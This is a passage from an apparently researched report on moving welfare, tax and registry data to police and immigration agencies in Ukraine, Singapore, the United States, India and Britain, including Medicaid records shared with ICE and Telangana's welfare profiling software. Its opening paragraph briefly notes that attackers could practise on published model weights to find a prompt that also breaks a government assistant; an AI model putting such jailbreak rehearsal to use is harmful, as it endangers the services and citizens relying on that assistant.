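A company that rents out a model from its own servers has more control over its use, because it can write limits on military use into the contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The publisher of open weights gives up that control over everyone, including the enemy. Bornyakov expects attacks on Siaivo immediately after its release. Russian hackers could practise on their own copy, without anyone watching, until they found a prompt that also worked on the Ukrainian government's assistant.

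Publishing the datasets would let lawyers and journalists check whether the model was trained on court records with real names, which nobody outside the project can do while the data is secret. It would also give the team a strong reason to remove personal details first. The greater danger comes later, when the ministry fine-tunes a version for Diia.AI, perhaps on real conversations and claims. The ministry would have no reason to publish that version, but it could pass it to another agency. A useful limit would forbid the ministry to share that version, or the conversations and registry records used to train it, for a different purpose.

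Ukraine already applies this kind of control to military data. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets up to 12 British defence companies train AI on Ukrainian combat footage through a platform called Avengers Labs. The companies work inside a protected system, and the footage cannot leave it. A welfare ministry could likewise let the police use its records on its own servers and under its own rules, instead of sending them a copy. It would also have to check what information left in the weights of any model the police trained there.

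### Separate models in Singapore

Singapore's government has kept its AI systems more separate. Open Government Products, a software team within the government, runs Pair, an assistant that helps civil servants write and research. The Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for the police, immigration, prison and other home-affairs services, has adapted a separate model, Phoenix, to their work. Both tools are for officials, so they are only partly comparable with Diia.AI, which serves citizens.

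What Phoenix learns from police material stays out of Pair, and the police can change their model without asking the rest of the government. Keeping the models separate duplicates some work, which is easier for a small, rich state to manage than for a country at war. But the separation covers only what is in the models. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets police officers order people to produce documents and data for an investigation, and an officer can then give those records to Phoenix with a question.

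## Medicaid records and immigration enforcement in the United States

Singapore's police order the release of records for a particular investigation, but in the United States the agency that oversees public health insurance gave immigration officers access to its records on tens of millions of people in 2025. In January 2026 it sent them a file on millions of people that went well beyond what a court had allowed. The agencies shared records, not a language model, but a lawsuit has made the government account for where the records went, so the public can see what happened to welfare records after a security agency received them.

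The states and the federal government jointly fund Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. States enrol members and, according to the California Department of Health Care Services, must send the federal government every member's name, address, date of birth and immigration status each month. The reports go to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

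People who are in the country unlawfully cannot enrol in federal Medicaid, but many appear in its records. Hospitals must stabilise anyone who arrives in an emergency, and "emergency Medicaid" reimburses them. Some states also pay for wider coverage themselves. According to a Stateline report in the Bangor Daily News, 14 states and the District of Columbia cover low-income children whatever their immigration status, and seven states and the District cover some adults. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counts about 1.6 million Californians and 500,000 New Yorkers among the people affected by the sharing of these records.

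### From a public promise to a formal agreement

From at least 2013, ICE had a policy against using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and the government told immigrant families about it on its health insurance website. CMS also told patients that it used their information only to run its health programmes.

The March 2025 presidential order against information silos put policies like these at risk. The order, which did not mention deportation, directed agency heads to rescind or change guidance that hindered the sharing of unclassified records. It also sought federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

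In June 2025 CMS began giving ICE data about Medicaid patients. The states that sued allege that it did so secretly and that officials inside the agency objected, according to *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a case summary by the university-run Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 9 July the two agencies signed a formal agreement that gave ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people. The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, reports that ICE officials could view the records between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. until 9 September and could not download them. These limits did little to narrow whose records officers could see.

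Twenty states sued on 1 July, and on 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco stopped DHS from using their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement and HHS from supplying it. His reasons, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), were procedural. American agencies must have a reasoned explanation for changing a policy, and a fuller one when people have relied on the old policy. Chhabria found no sign that the agencies had considered the harm to Medicaid, or whether ICE could manage with only the addresses of people in the country illegally. He called the change a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal". But he wrote that nothing appeared to make such sharing unlawful in every case, and he refused to order a public consultation.

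The agencies produced their explanation, and CMS published a notice of the new policy on 25 November. By this time Kentucky and Wisconsin had joined the lawsuit, making 22 states. On 29 December, in a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Chhabria accepted the core of the policy. CMS could share Medicaid data about people "not lawfully residing in the United States", but only their citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If it could not separate those details from a citizen's or lawful resident's data, or from health records, it could not share them.

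The judge blocked everything else because he could not tell what the agencies meant to share. The government had told him at a hearing that month that ICE could obtain information only about people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but it later wrote in a brief that the policy did not rule out sharing information about citizens. His order protects only data from the states that sued, and no court has limited what ICE can obtain from CMS about patients in the other 28.

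### Why the law favoured ICE

The Privacy Act of 1974 contains the nearest American equivalent of purpose limitation. A federal agency may not disclose someone's record without consent unless an exception applies. The "routine use" exception allows disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record, if the agency has published a notice describing that use. Finding a patient to deport hardly seems compatible with paying the patient's hospital bill. But ICE didn't need this exception, because the act has another for law enforcement, which Chhabria cited. It requires the head of the requesting agency to specify in writing the records sought and the enforcement activity they are for, but it doesn't require that purpose to be compatible with the original one.

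The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so the immigrants ICE most wanted to find had no rights under it.

Chhabria relied mainly on a 1952 immigration statute, which provides that any information in a federal department's records about the "identity and location of aliens" in the country "shall be made available" to the immigration authorities on request. The states argued that ICE's right to request information did not authorize CMS to provide it. Chhabria replied that the right would be meaningless unless agencies had to comply. In a footnote to his August order, he had already doubted whether CMS could keep its privacy policy if DHS objected, so patients may have relied for more than a decade on a promise that CMS had no legal power to keep.

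In 1952 an official who wanted an address would have needed a clerk to look for a paper file, which limited how many people the government could trace this way. The same legal wording now applies to a database that software can search in seconds. It does not require the government to weigh the intrusion against the seriousness of the offence, as German courts do when police search administrative data.

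The states also cited health privacy rules and the Social Security Act, but those arguments failed. The privacy rules allow disclosure for law enforcement, and the act allows disclosures that another federal law provides for. The states argued that the act also requires CMS to issue its own regulation before sharing anything. Chhabria rejected this reading because it would let CMS defeat an instruction from Congress by not writing the regulation.

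The silo order had less legal effect than its prominence suggests. A president can tell agencies to drop their own guidance but can't repeal a statute that protects records, and the December ruling did not depend on the order. The order may matter more in future, because another law Chhabria cited gives the secretary of homeland security access to other agencies' information "as the President may further provide", which seems to let a president widen that access by order.

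### What ELITE does with an address

ICE often knows whom it wants to deport but not where they live. The data company Palantir built ICE an application called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, the application puts possible targets on a map, and an officer can open a dossier on each of them. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live.

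Each address has a "confidence score" of up to 100. In 404 Media's account of the user guide, reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one example scores 98.95 and another 77.25. The score reflects how recent the address is and which source supplied it. The listed sources include both HHS and the federal agency that handles immigration applications, as well as CLEAR, which is probably the commercial database of that name sold by Thomson Reuters.

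Health records are valuable to ICE because someone who has moved three times since an immigration hearing may still give a clinic the right address, where letters about treatment and coverage are sent. The score has an obvious weakness, since it rates the address and not the household. Even if a target does live at an address scored 98.95, officers may also meet the target's citizen children there, or a lodger who has nothing to do with the case.

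The evidence that ELITE used Medicaid data is good but incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that the application takes in Medicaid data, and neither Palantir nor DHS answered its questions. The user guide lists HHS as a source, but HHS also runs other programmes. Government lawyers told the states in February and March 2026 that the Medicaid data was not in ICE's enforcement databases, but did not specify whether this included the data ICE had obtained in the summer of 2025. The states later objected that the government's promise to delete data received since the December ruling did not cover data ICE had received earlier. The addresses in ELITE could have come from those earlier transfers, but no public document shows whether they did.

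ELITE is part of Palantir's growing work for the government. Fortune also reported that the company has a $30 million contract, running through 2027, to design ImmigrationOS, an AI platform for tracking immigrants' movements. The EFF, an American digital rights group, had warned that the government would use Palantir to merge its records into one searchable, AI-driven system, and it regards ELITE as the first evidence of this. ELITE, a map with scored addresses, is well short of such a system, but adding another agency's addresses to it is easier than building a new one. Shared platforms create the same problem elsewhere.

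### The file that ICE could not delete

For administrative reasons, Chhabria kept his August injunction in force until 5 January 2026. Two days later CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. It also sent a dataset of refugees in Minnesota that included American citizens.

Unaware of this, the states spent January and February asking the government to confirm that the data of people with green cards, visas or asylum was excluded from the sharing. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the replies. On 6 February, government lawyers answered that a green card was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was legally present, because its holder could still be deported after committing a crime. On 20 February, they wrote that ICE was "still trying to wrap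 its arms around" the dataset's edge cases. The lawyers had asked ICE to quarantine the data in the meantime.

The lawyers' accounts of the file's contents are hard to reconcile. In February they said that ICE had drawn its requests from its own list of removal cases. In late March they said that CMS had sent data on everyone listed as a non-citizen in the Medicaid database. If the March account is right, CMS applied a much wider filter than the court's, since most categories of non-citizen can live in the country lawfully.

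CMS might have struggled to identify the patients whose data the court allowed it to share. Leonardo Cuello, a health policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the Association of Health Care Journalists that emergency Medicaid does not require patients to disclose their immigration status, and that the data systems do not separate undocumented patients from many lawful immigrants who don't qualify for full coverage. Judge Chhabria had foreseen this problem and ordered CMS not to share data that it could not separate, but CMS shared it anyway.

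By mid-March, ICE could filter the dataset itself by comparing it with its list of people under final deportation orders and keeping only those people. The resulting file would have fitted the court's order, but ICE would already have received the details of everyone else in the dataset.

On 26 March the states asked the court to enforce its order. Shortly before they filed, the government had promised that ICE would delete the data it had received since the ruling. At the hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until Chhabria had clarified the limits, as Adlin reports in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (2026). Chhabria warned that if the government could not be careful with the information, it could not use it. In late May he paused the sharing himself, after officials admitted that the January transfers had broken his order.

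NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that the government had to admit more in July. CMS had been trying to send ICE data from states outside the lawsuit but sent the January dataset again by mistake. Alberto Briseno, a section chief in an ICE investigations unit, told the court that staff had deleted the file and had not used it for law enforcement. A wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original January version.

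ICE had also given the dataset to Palantir. When the states asked how the government had made sure that its contractors deleted the data, it answered that staff had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it from the chat. The government produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset, and that its employees see customers' data only to help integrate and analyse it. ICE probably sent the file for that purpose, since someone has to prepare a large dataset before officers can search it. If so, the work of loading the data began before or while the government was assuring the states that the data was in quarantine.

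Nobody has shown that ICE arrested anyone because of the January file. The government denies using it, but the denial would be difficult to check. Briseno told the court that the searches had revealed "technological difficulties" in guaranteeing that ICE had found every variation of the file. Someone may have renamed a copy or pasted part of it into a spreadsheet, and deleting an attachment from a chat does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

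Addresses are especially hard to control because an officer can find the same one elsewhere. If an agent saw an address in the Medicaid file and then looked it up in a commercial database, the case record might show only the commercial source. A person arrested at home would have no way of knowing that the agent had first seen the address in Medicaid data. ELITE notes where an address came from, which would help an auditor, but the label "HHS" does not show whether the transfer was lawful.

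CMS could have avoided most of this by keeping the file. ICE would have sent it a list of people with final deportation orders, and CMS would have returned the permitted details for those it found. A mistake would then have exposed some extra addresses instead of millions. The software Estonia and Singapore use to check an officer's declared purpose also works only while the data stays in a system that can block the request. The July 2025 agreement banned downloads, which at least left such checks possible, but CMS gave up that option in January.

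A government can also request a small number of records and let a judge settle any dispute before they are handed over. In November 2026, in a separate case, a federal judge ordered New York City to comply with a subpoena for information about the residents of one Bronx homeless shelter (Scripps News, *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC*, 2026). The residents may be no better off than the Medicaid patients, but the city knew which records the federal government wanted and could object first.

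### The position in December 2026

Despite these failures, the government asked Chhabria in July to let ICE have data on a wider group, potentially every immigrant without permanent status. On 3 September he ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about letting ICE have data on people who came to the country as children and have Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, and on people from countries in crisis who have Temporary Protected Status. Both groups have temporary permission to stay. "They are here lawfully," he said. He ordered the government and the 22 states to agree on the injunction's proper scope, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports.

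That is the latest known ruling as of early December 2026. The injunction is still temporary, pending a final judgment, and it is unclear whether the May pause has ended. The rule is still clearer for most people in the 22 states than it was a year ago, because the records of citizens, permanent residents and visa holders are off limits to immigration enforcement. Patients in the other 28 states have no such court protection.

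### Tax addresses under a stricter law

ICE also wanted addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority. Many undocumented workers file tax returns, which include their address. Tax records have much stronger legal protection than Medicaid records. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential unless the code itself authorises disclosure. Congress tightened the section in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had sought its opponents' tax files. An agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax can obtain some information, including an address, but it must make a written request that gives the taxpayer's name and address and explains why the information is relevant. The officials who receive the information must be working personally and directly on the criminal matter. Deportation is normally a civil process, so it does not qualify by itself.

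In April 2025 the IRS and ICE signed an agreement in which they promised to follow these rules. In May a federal judge refused to block it, according to an Associated Press story in TribLive. In August ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November a different judge blocked the IRS from sharing taxpayer information for immigration purposes.

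The stricter tax statute explains much of the contrast with Medicaid. The November judge could check the IRS's conduct against specific requirements. In the Medicaid case, Chhabria found that a law required CMS to hand over basic details, so he could object to a poor explanation and an unclear scope but had no ground for keeping every address from ICE. Because the tax code requires a request about each taxpayer, it also pushed the agencies towards matching names. The IRS returned addresses for fewer than 4% of the people on ICE's list, whereas CMS sent a file that included people ICE had no reason to look for.

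The May and November rulings concerned the same statute, so the statute alone cannot explain why they differed. The first judge was considering an agreement that complied on paper, while by November there was an actual transfer to examine. The block came after ICE had received 47,000 addresses and could not undo that transfer. Strict confidentiality rules gave the taxpayers a better chance in court than the Medicaid patients had, but in both cases the government moved the data before a judge could decide whether it should.

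### The government's case and the states' case

The government's simplest argument is that Congress has already entitled ICE to the addresses it gets from Medicaid, because immigrants must normally report their address to DHS. ICE argued that people in the country unlawfully can't reasonably rely on a health agency to keep their address from the immigration authorities, and that such reliance deserves "little to no weight". Chhabria called the government's interest in enforcement "certainly legitimate". DHS has also appealed to public safety. Its spokeswoman told Bloomberg Law that the sharing was essential to identify who is in the country, "including violent criminals" (*Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE*, 2025). Accurate addresses may spare some households a mistaken raid, but that depends on ICE using them more carefully than it handled the file.

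HHS gave another reason in the same article, which was to ensure that Medicaid benefits go only to people lawfully entitled to them. This would justify checking patients' immigration status, but benefit offices can already do that by querying a DHS system called SAVE, which does not require the welfare system to disclose anyone's home address. An undocumented person's name in the Medicaid records also does not suggest fraud, since federal law provides for emergency care and the states chose to fund the rest.

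The states base their case on having enrolled people for decades on the understanding that their information would be used only to run the programme. California says the change breaks a 60-year commitment. If immigrants stay away, the states expect sicker patients, unpaid hospital bills and lost federal funding. They also say they can't honestly tell patients who is at risk, because the government won't tell the states. The July disclosures made this complaint much stronger, since any assurance the states had passed on from the government in the spring would have been wrong.

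The states' legal position is weaker than their practical one, because they have won mostly on the government's failure to explain itself and then on its breaches of the court's order. Judge Chhabria was "somewhat skeptical" of their constitutional argument that the government had added a new condition to Medicaid money after they had accepted it. The states can't protect patients by withholding the data, because federal law requires the monthly reports. The remaining option is to collect less data, and the Association of Health Care Journalists notes that some clinics now record as little sensitive information as possible.

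### Whether patients stay away

In a survey of immigrant adults by the New York Times and KFF, a health policy research organisation, about 14% said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since early 2025 because of immigration-related concerns. Roughly half were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers would share information with immigration agents. These figures come from the Association of Health Care Journalists' summary of the survey.

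The 14% can't be read as the effect of the Medicaid transfers. The question covered every immigration-related worry, including the fear of meeting agents on the way to a clinic, and ICE was carrying out large operations in several cities at the time. The 14% is also self-reported and includes relatives' behaviour, so it isn't the share of immigrants who missed care. The figure on concern is more relevant, but many worried people still see a doctor.

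Direct evidence about the data sharing comes mostly from court papers. A patient at Esperanza Health Center in Chicago delayed her first prenatal visit until her third trimester because she feared that enrolling in Medicaid would expose her husband to deportation. By then she had complications that earlier visits could have addressed. Another patient would not apply on behalf of her child, an American citizen, in case ICE used the application to find her. Medicaid officials in four states also described immigrants leaving the programme. These declarations show how fear can keep people from enrolling or seeking care, but the states gathered them to support their lawsuit, and they don't show how common such cases are.

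In 2019 the first Trump administration tightened the "public charge" rule, under which officials can refuse a green card to someone likely to depend on benefits. A brief by the National Health Law Program (2025), an American legal advocacy group, cites a 2020 study by Randy Capps and colleagues that found a steep decline in benefit use by immigrant families in census data. This is firmer evidence than the clinic's reports because it covers the whole country. However, those families feared a different threat, that using benefits would harm an immigration application. The economy was also strong in the years before the pandemic, which reduces claims regardless of immigration fears.

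Measuring the same effect in Medicaid now will be difficult. California stopped enrolling new undocumented adults in its state-funded coverage in January 2026, and Illinois ended its programme for those aged 42 to 64 in July 2025. Enrolment would have fallen in both states even if nobody had feared ICE. A convincing study would need to compare groups whose eligibility did not change, such as citizen children with and without immigrant parents, ideally in both states covered by the injunction and states that are not.

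The deterrent is also hardest to defend when it affects children. Cuello says about half of emergency Medicaid spending goes to labour and delivery, so many of the patients who stay away will be pregnant women whose babies will be American citizens. Chhabria's order bars ICE from having a citizen child's record. But the mother in Chicago was deciding whether to put her own address on a government form, and she would have needed to trust both the order and the agencies' ability to follow it.

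## India's population register and welfare profiling

Police in India can now look up a suspect's relatives in the National Population Register, which lists about 1.19 billion residents by household. The Hindu reported in December 2025 that the government had linked the register to NATGRID, a search platform for police and intelligence agencies. In the southern state of Telangana, software that reportedly began as a police tool for profiling suspects now helps officials decide which families get subsidised food. Both systems rely on entity resolution, which means deciding which records in different databases describe the same person.

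### Why India built NATGRID

The government conceived NATGRID, the National Intelligence Grid, after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008. David Headley, an American who scouted the targets, had visited India several times between 2006 and 2009. The Week's *NATGRID asks states to use its database to control criminal activities* (2025) reports that officials blamed the failure to detect his movements partly on the lack of real-time information. Kumar's *NATGRID* (2026) adds that useful flight, hotel, phone and bank records existed, but in unconnected databases.

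Headley's case is a good argument for linking travel records but a weaker one for adding a register of residents, which would probably not have listed a visitor. Headley had also changed his name from Daood Gilani in an American court, so an Indian search could have traced his trips under the new name without connecting it to the old one.

*Functions of NATGRID* (2014), a minister's written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, describes a modest mandate. NATGRID would automate the collation of intelligence, then done by hand, by connecting more than 21 sources, such as phone companies, banks and airlines. Even if this gives the police only speed and no new powers, speed alone can widen the reach of an old power, as it did with the American statute of 1952.

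At a counter-terrorism conference on 26 December 2025, the home minister, Amit Shah, asked agencies to replace "Need to Know" with "Duty to Share" and compared data in silos to "a gun without bullets", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Shri Amit Shah inaugurates ‘Anti-Terrorism Conference-2025’* (2025). He also wanted to make NATGRID mandatory in certain types of investigation. A month earlier, Narendra Modi had told police to link NATGRID's databases through AI, according to the prime minister's website, PMINDIA.

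Neither official account mentions the population register. The evidence for the link is The Hindu's report, published on the day of Shah's speech and summarised in *Govt. links intel grid to National Population Register* (2025) by Vision IAS, a company that coaches civil service candidates. The link may be older than the report implies. *India upgrades ‘NATGRID’ intelligence database with 105 facial entries for enhanced surveillance* (2024), an April article in Organiser, a weekly that supports the government, had already listed the register among NATGRID's sources.

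### Who can search, and what Gandiva adds

NATGRID sends an officer's query to databases that other bodies run. Only ten central agencies could use it at first, including the Intelligence Bureau and the foreign intelligence service. State police officers can now use it too if they are superintendents (who typically run a district's force) or higher. Together, the agencies and police make about 45,000 requests a month.

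The system classes requests as non-sensitive, sensitive or highly sensitive. Requests for bank statements and financial transactions are highly sensitive, and Kumar explains that officers must be more senior to request more intrusive data. The software logs each search with the officer's name and the time. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Linking NATGRID with NPR*, another coaching company's summary, officers must also state a purpose, and senior officers oversee the queries. Officers do not need a First Information Report, the document Indian police use to formally open a criminal case. An officer can therefore search for someone before there is a case that an auditor could check the stated purpose against.

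About 1,500 requests a day in a country of 1.4 billion people doesn't suggest that police are searching for everyone. The number of requests that senior officers refuse would be a better test of the oversight. NATGRID's managers treat more use as success. In July 2025 its chief executive, Piyush Goyal, wrote to state police chiefs asking them to increase the number of active users. He commended five states as "top performers" and praised Tamil Nadu for quadrupling the number of officers who ran at least one query in a month. A superintendent under this pressure has a reason to run unnecessary searches and can easily enter a purpose for them. Goyal also encouraged searches for general crime control, which goes well beyond the counterterrorism work that had justified the project.

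Gandiva, NATGRID's analysis tool, can compare a suspect's photograph with the pictures on driving licences and the identity documents people show when they buy a phone connection. Biometric Update's *Indian biometric counterterrorism database passes 1B entries* reports that NATGRID has more than a billion facial images. Entity resolution then joins the matching person's phone, vehicle and travel records into one profile. Using the population register, Gandiva can add the names of the suspect's family.

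Critics see the register as different in kind from the platform's other sources. GKToday's *From 26/11 to NATGRID* argues that it shifts the platform from tracking events linked to suspects to mapping whole populations. Flight records cover people who flew, but the register includes children and people who have never had a bank account, because officials went door to door asking who lived in each home. However, a kidnapper's relatives are an obvious place to start a search, and police have always asked neighbours about them.

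The register's data is also old. According to a home ministry report cited in The Wire's *Will the CAA Rules Unravel a ‘Chronology’ That Lets Loose an NRC-NPR?*, officials collected it in 2010 and updated it in 2015 and 2016, except in Assam and Meghalaya. Many of the people listed as sharing a home have since married, moved or died, so an officer who relies on the register could question a lodger who has since moved out.

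The government may soon update the National Population Register. The India Forum's *Making Sense of the National Population Register* (2026) infers from the design of the 2026–27 census form that officials will collect data for the census and the register together, and objects that the two need different data. The law also treats them differently. The Census Act of 1948 closes individual census answers to inspection and bars their use as evidence in most cases, while the register comes under citizenship rules from 2003. Those rules make the register the first step towards a National Register of Citizens, which is why many Indians who lack papers already fear it. The government had earlier said that it had not decided to update the register during this census.

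Ghosh (2026), in *Police, Investigating Agencies Can Be Allowed To Access GST Data Via NATGRID*, reported in October that the council in charge of India's goods and services tax was likely to consider giving police access to tax data on request through NATGRID.

### From police profiles to ration cards

Al Jazeera investigated Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, with The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reprints the investigation. According to the investigation, the company Posidex built the software in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, to profile "people of interest". The state tried it on food subsidies the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The journalists interviewed state officials and read bidding records, but they do not identify their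 source for the claim that it was built for the police.

On this account, the welfare offices adopted a profiling method from the police. The software searches as many as 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to one person and combines them into a profile. A family can get a food security card, which entitles it to cheap grain, only if its income is below a limit and it has no four-wheeled vehicle, business or regular salaried job. If the software finds a close enough match with a record that would break one of these conditions, it marks the family as ineligible.

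Officials could overrule the software, but they had to supply reasons and evidence. Accepting its answer took no effort.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her ration card in 2016. The authorities did not act on her renewal application for four years, then rejected it in 2021 on the grounds that her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, owned a car. A local charity found the car's registration number and traced it to a man named Syed Hyder Ali, and officials accepted that the software had made a mistake. They then refused her again because of her family's income, wrongly, according to the investigation. In January 2024 she was still waiting, and was paying about 40 rupees a kilogram for rice that would have cost her one rupee with the card.

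Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, defended the system to Al Jazeera by saying that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a serious point, since a poor family may have no defence against an official who wants a bribe. But the state refused to release the software's source code or data formats because Posidex had "rights over" them, so a family that suspects a mistake can't check how the software made it. The Caravan reports that the petition in the main court case described families who learned their cards were invalid only when a shop refused them food.

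Samagra Vedika is one of several such systems in India. The Reporters' Collective's *Algorithm's Snatch Welfare from Poor* counts at least half a dozen states that have adopted profiling software for welfare, and reports errors such as living pensioners being recorded as dead. Welfare offices in Britain and the Netherlands have also stopped benefits after matching records.

### How often the matches were wrong

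Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Some of the cancellations came before the software. In April 2022, in a case brought by the activist S.Q. Masood, India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check about 1.9 million cancelled cards by visiting the families. The judges said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute.

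By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a fresh check and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

That figure is the best available measure of the harm, but it isn't the software's error rate. Families had filed no application for about three-quarters of the cancelled cards. Some of those families no longer qualified and knew it, while others had moved away, never heard about the checks or given up. Some families that officials approved in 2022 may also have become poorer since losing their cards. And the officials reviewing the software's results had trusted it before, which would tend to keep approvals low.

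The state claims that the software links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. Even if this is true, the error rate can be much higher among families who lose a benefit than among all families. Suppose the software checks a million families, of whom 50,000 own a car. If it identifies all the owners and wrongly links a car to 1% of the other 950,000 families, it flags 59,500 families, and 9,500 of them, about one in six, have no car.

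The developers can require a closer match, but the software will then miss more real car owners. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Al Jazeera that governments have a financial reason to prefer wrongly flagging people as car owners, because they must find enough ineligible claimants to justify the system's cost. Amnesty International (2024) published a technical explainer on entity resolution in response to the Telangana cases. The state kept using the software. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the software would also screen applications for new cards.

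### One false match in a welfare office and a police station

Two invented men show how the same error would affect someone in each system. P. Ravi Kumar is a porter in Hyderabad, and B. Ravi Kumar owns a car that police have linked to an extortion gang. In Telangana the initial often stands for a family name, and some databases leave it out. Both men's records give 1 January 1975 as their date of birth, because officials often enter 1 January when someone knows only their birth year. Software that compares names and birth dates would score them as almost certainly the same person. Only their addresses differ, which doesn't rule out a match because people move.

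In the welfare system, the mistaken car record makes the porter's family ineligible. They find out within weeks, when the ration shop turns them away. Like Bismillah Bee, the porter may spend years trying to prove that he doesn't own a car, but he knows his family has lost its rations and which office to complain to.

If the police search for the car's owner, the same match puts the porter's phone number, home and journeys into the gang member's profile. The population register adds the porter's wife and children, and the cousin who lived with them in 2015. A senior officer may then approve a search of the porter's bank statements because the request looks reasonable. The log would show that an authorised officer searched for a real suspect, so an auditor would see nothing wrong, and the porter would not know that any of this had happened.

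The police are more likely than the welfare office to catch the mistake, because they need evidence to charge someone. A competent detective would probably notice that the porter can't drive, and would have reason to check, because the real suspect is still free. The danger is a raid or an arrest before that check. Photographs would help to tell the two men apart, but face matching also produces many false matches in a large database. If a tool wrongly matched only one face in a million, a search of a billion images would still return about a thousand strangers.

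A welfare official who separated the two men's records would not protect the porter from the police, because Gandiva makes its own matches from the source databases.

### The privacy tests and the exemptions

In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges unanimously recognised a constitutional right to privacy. The lead opinion held that any intrusion must be authorised by law, serve a legitimate state aim and be proportionate to that aim. Another judge added a fourth test, requiring procedural safeguards against abuse. The lead opinion's examples of legitimate aims include national security, the investigation of crime and preventing the waste of welfare money, so both NATGRID and Samagra Vedika would probably pass the legitimate-aim test.

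A cabinet committee approved NATGRID, but no act of parliament sets out which databases it may search or for which offences. IAS Gyan's *NATIONAL INTELLIGENCE GRID (NATGRID) EXPLAINED* also raises concern about its limited legislative backing. The government could cite the police's existing statutory power to demand documents, but that power is tied to an investigation, inquiry or trial, which makes it an awkward basis for searches before the police have opened a case.

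Samagra Vedika has more difficulty meeting the tests of proportionality and procedure. Masood's lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, argued that cancelling cards based only on a computer's output violated the Puttaswamy judgment. The court later ordered home visits, a safeguard the state should have used before it cancelled any cards.

In 2018, India's Supreme Court came closest to addressing whether welfare data can be moved to security agencies when it ruled on Aadhaar, the biometric identity number that Indians use to claim benefits. It accepted Aadhaar for welfare but struck down a clause that let a joint secretary, a senior civil servant, order the disclosure of Aadhaar data for national security. The judges wanted a higher-ranking official, and preferably also a judge, to be involved. In 2019, Parliament raised the required rank but did not require a judge. The ruling does not cover the population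 register, and users of NATGRID, the National Intelligence Grid, can see the register's family details without the involvement of such an official or a judge.

According to the government's Press Information Bureau, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires organisations to handle data lawfully and with users' consent. But the act has wide exceptions. The state may use data without fresh consent to provide benefits, and the central government can exempt any state body from the whole act on grounds such as security or public order. Even without such an exemption, most of the act's duties do not apply when an organisation uses data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence.

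One of those duties, which matters to the two Ravi Kumars, is to ensure that data is accurate and complete if an organisation is likely to use it for a decision about someone. The act also gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. The porter could rely on both the duty and the right against the welfare department once the main provisions take effect, for which the government's November 2025 rules allowed 18 months, but not against the police while they were investigating an offence. He would also struggle to discover the mistake, because the government has exempted NATGRID from India's freedom of information law since 2011, except for allegations of corruption or human rights violations.

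## Linked records used to stop benefits in Britain and the Netherlands

Telangana's welfare offices reportedly adopted a profiling method from the police, whereas Britain's tax authority used records from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, immigration and policing. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which also pays child benefit, used the ministry's passenger data to look for parents who had moved abroad. In the late summer and autumn of 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, most of whom turned out to be entitled to the money. The Dutch government had already lost a court case over SyRI, a system that linked welfare, tax and other records to flag likely fraud. Both governments relied on records shared between agencies and did not use a language model for this.

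### How passenger data reached the child benefit office

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and a claimant must normally live in the United Kingdom. HMRC checks this when someone first claims but may then have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can receive the money for years. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC estimated all child benefit fraud and error at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. HMRC originally thought emigration accounted for £10 million to £30 million a year.

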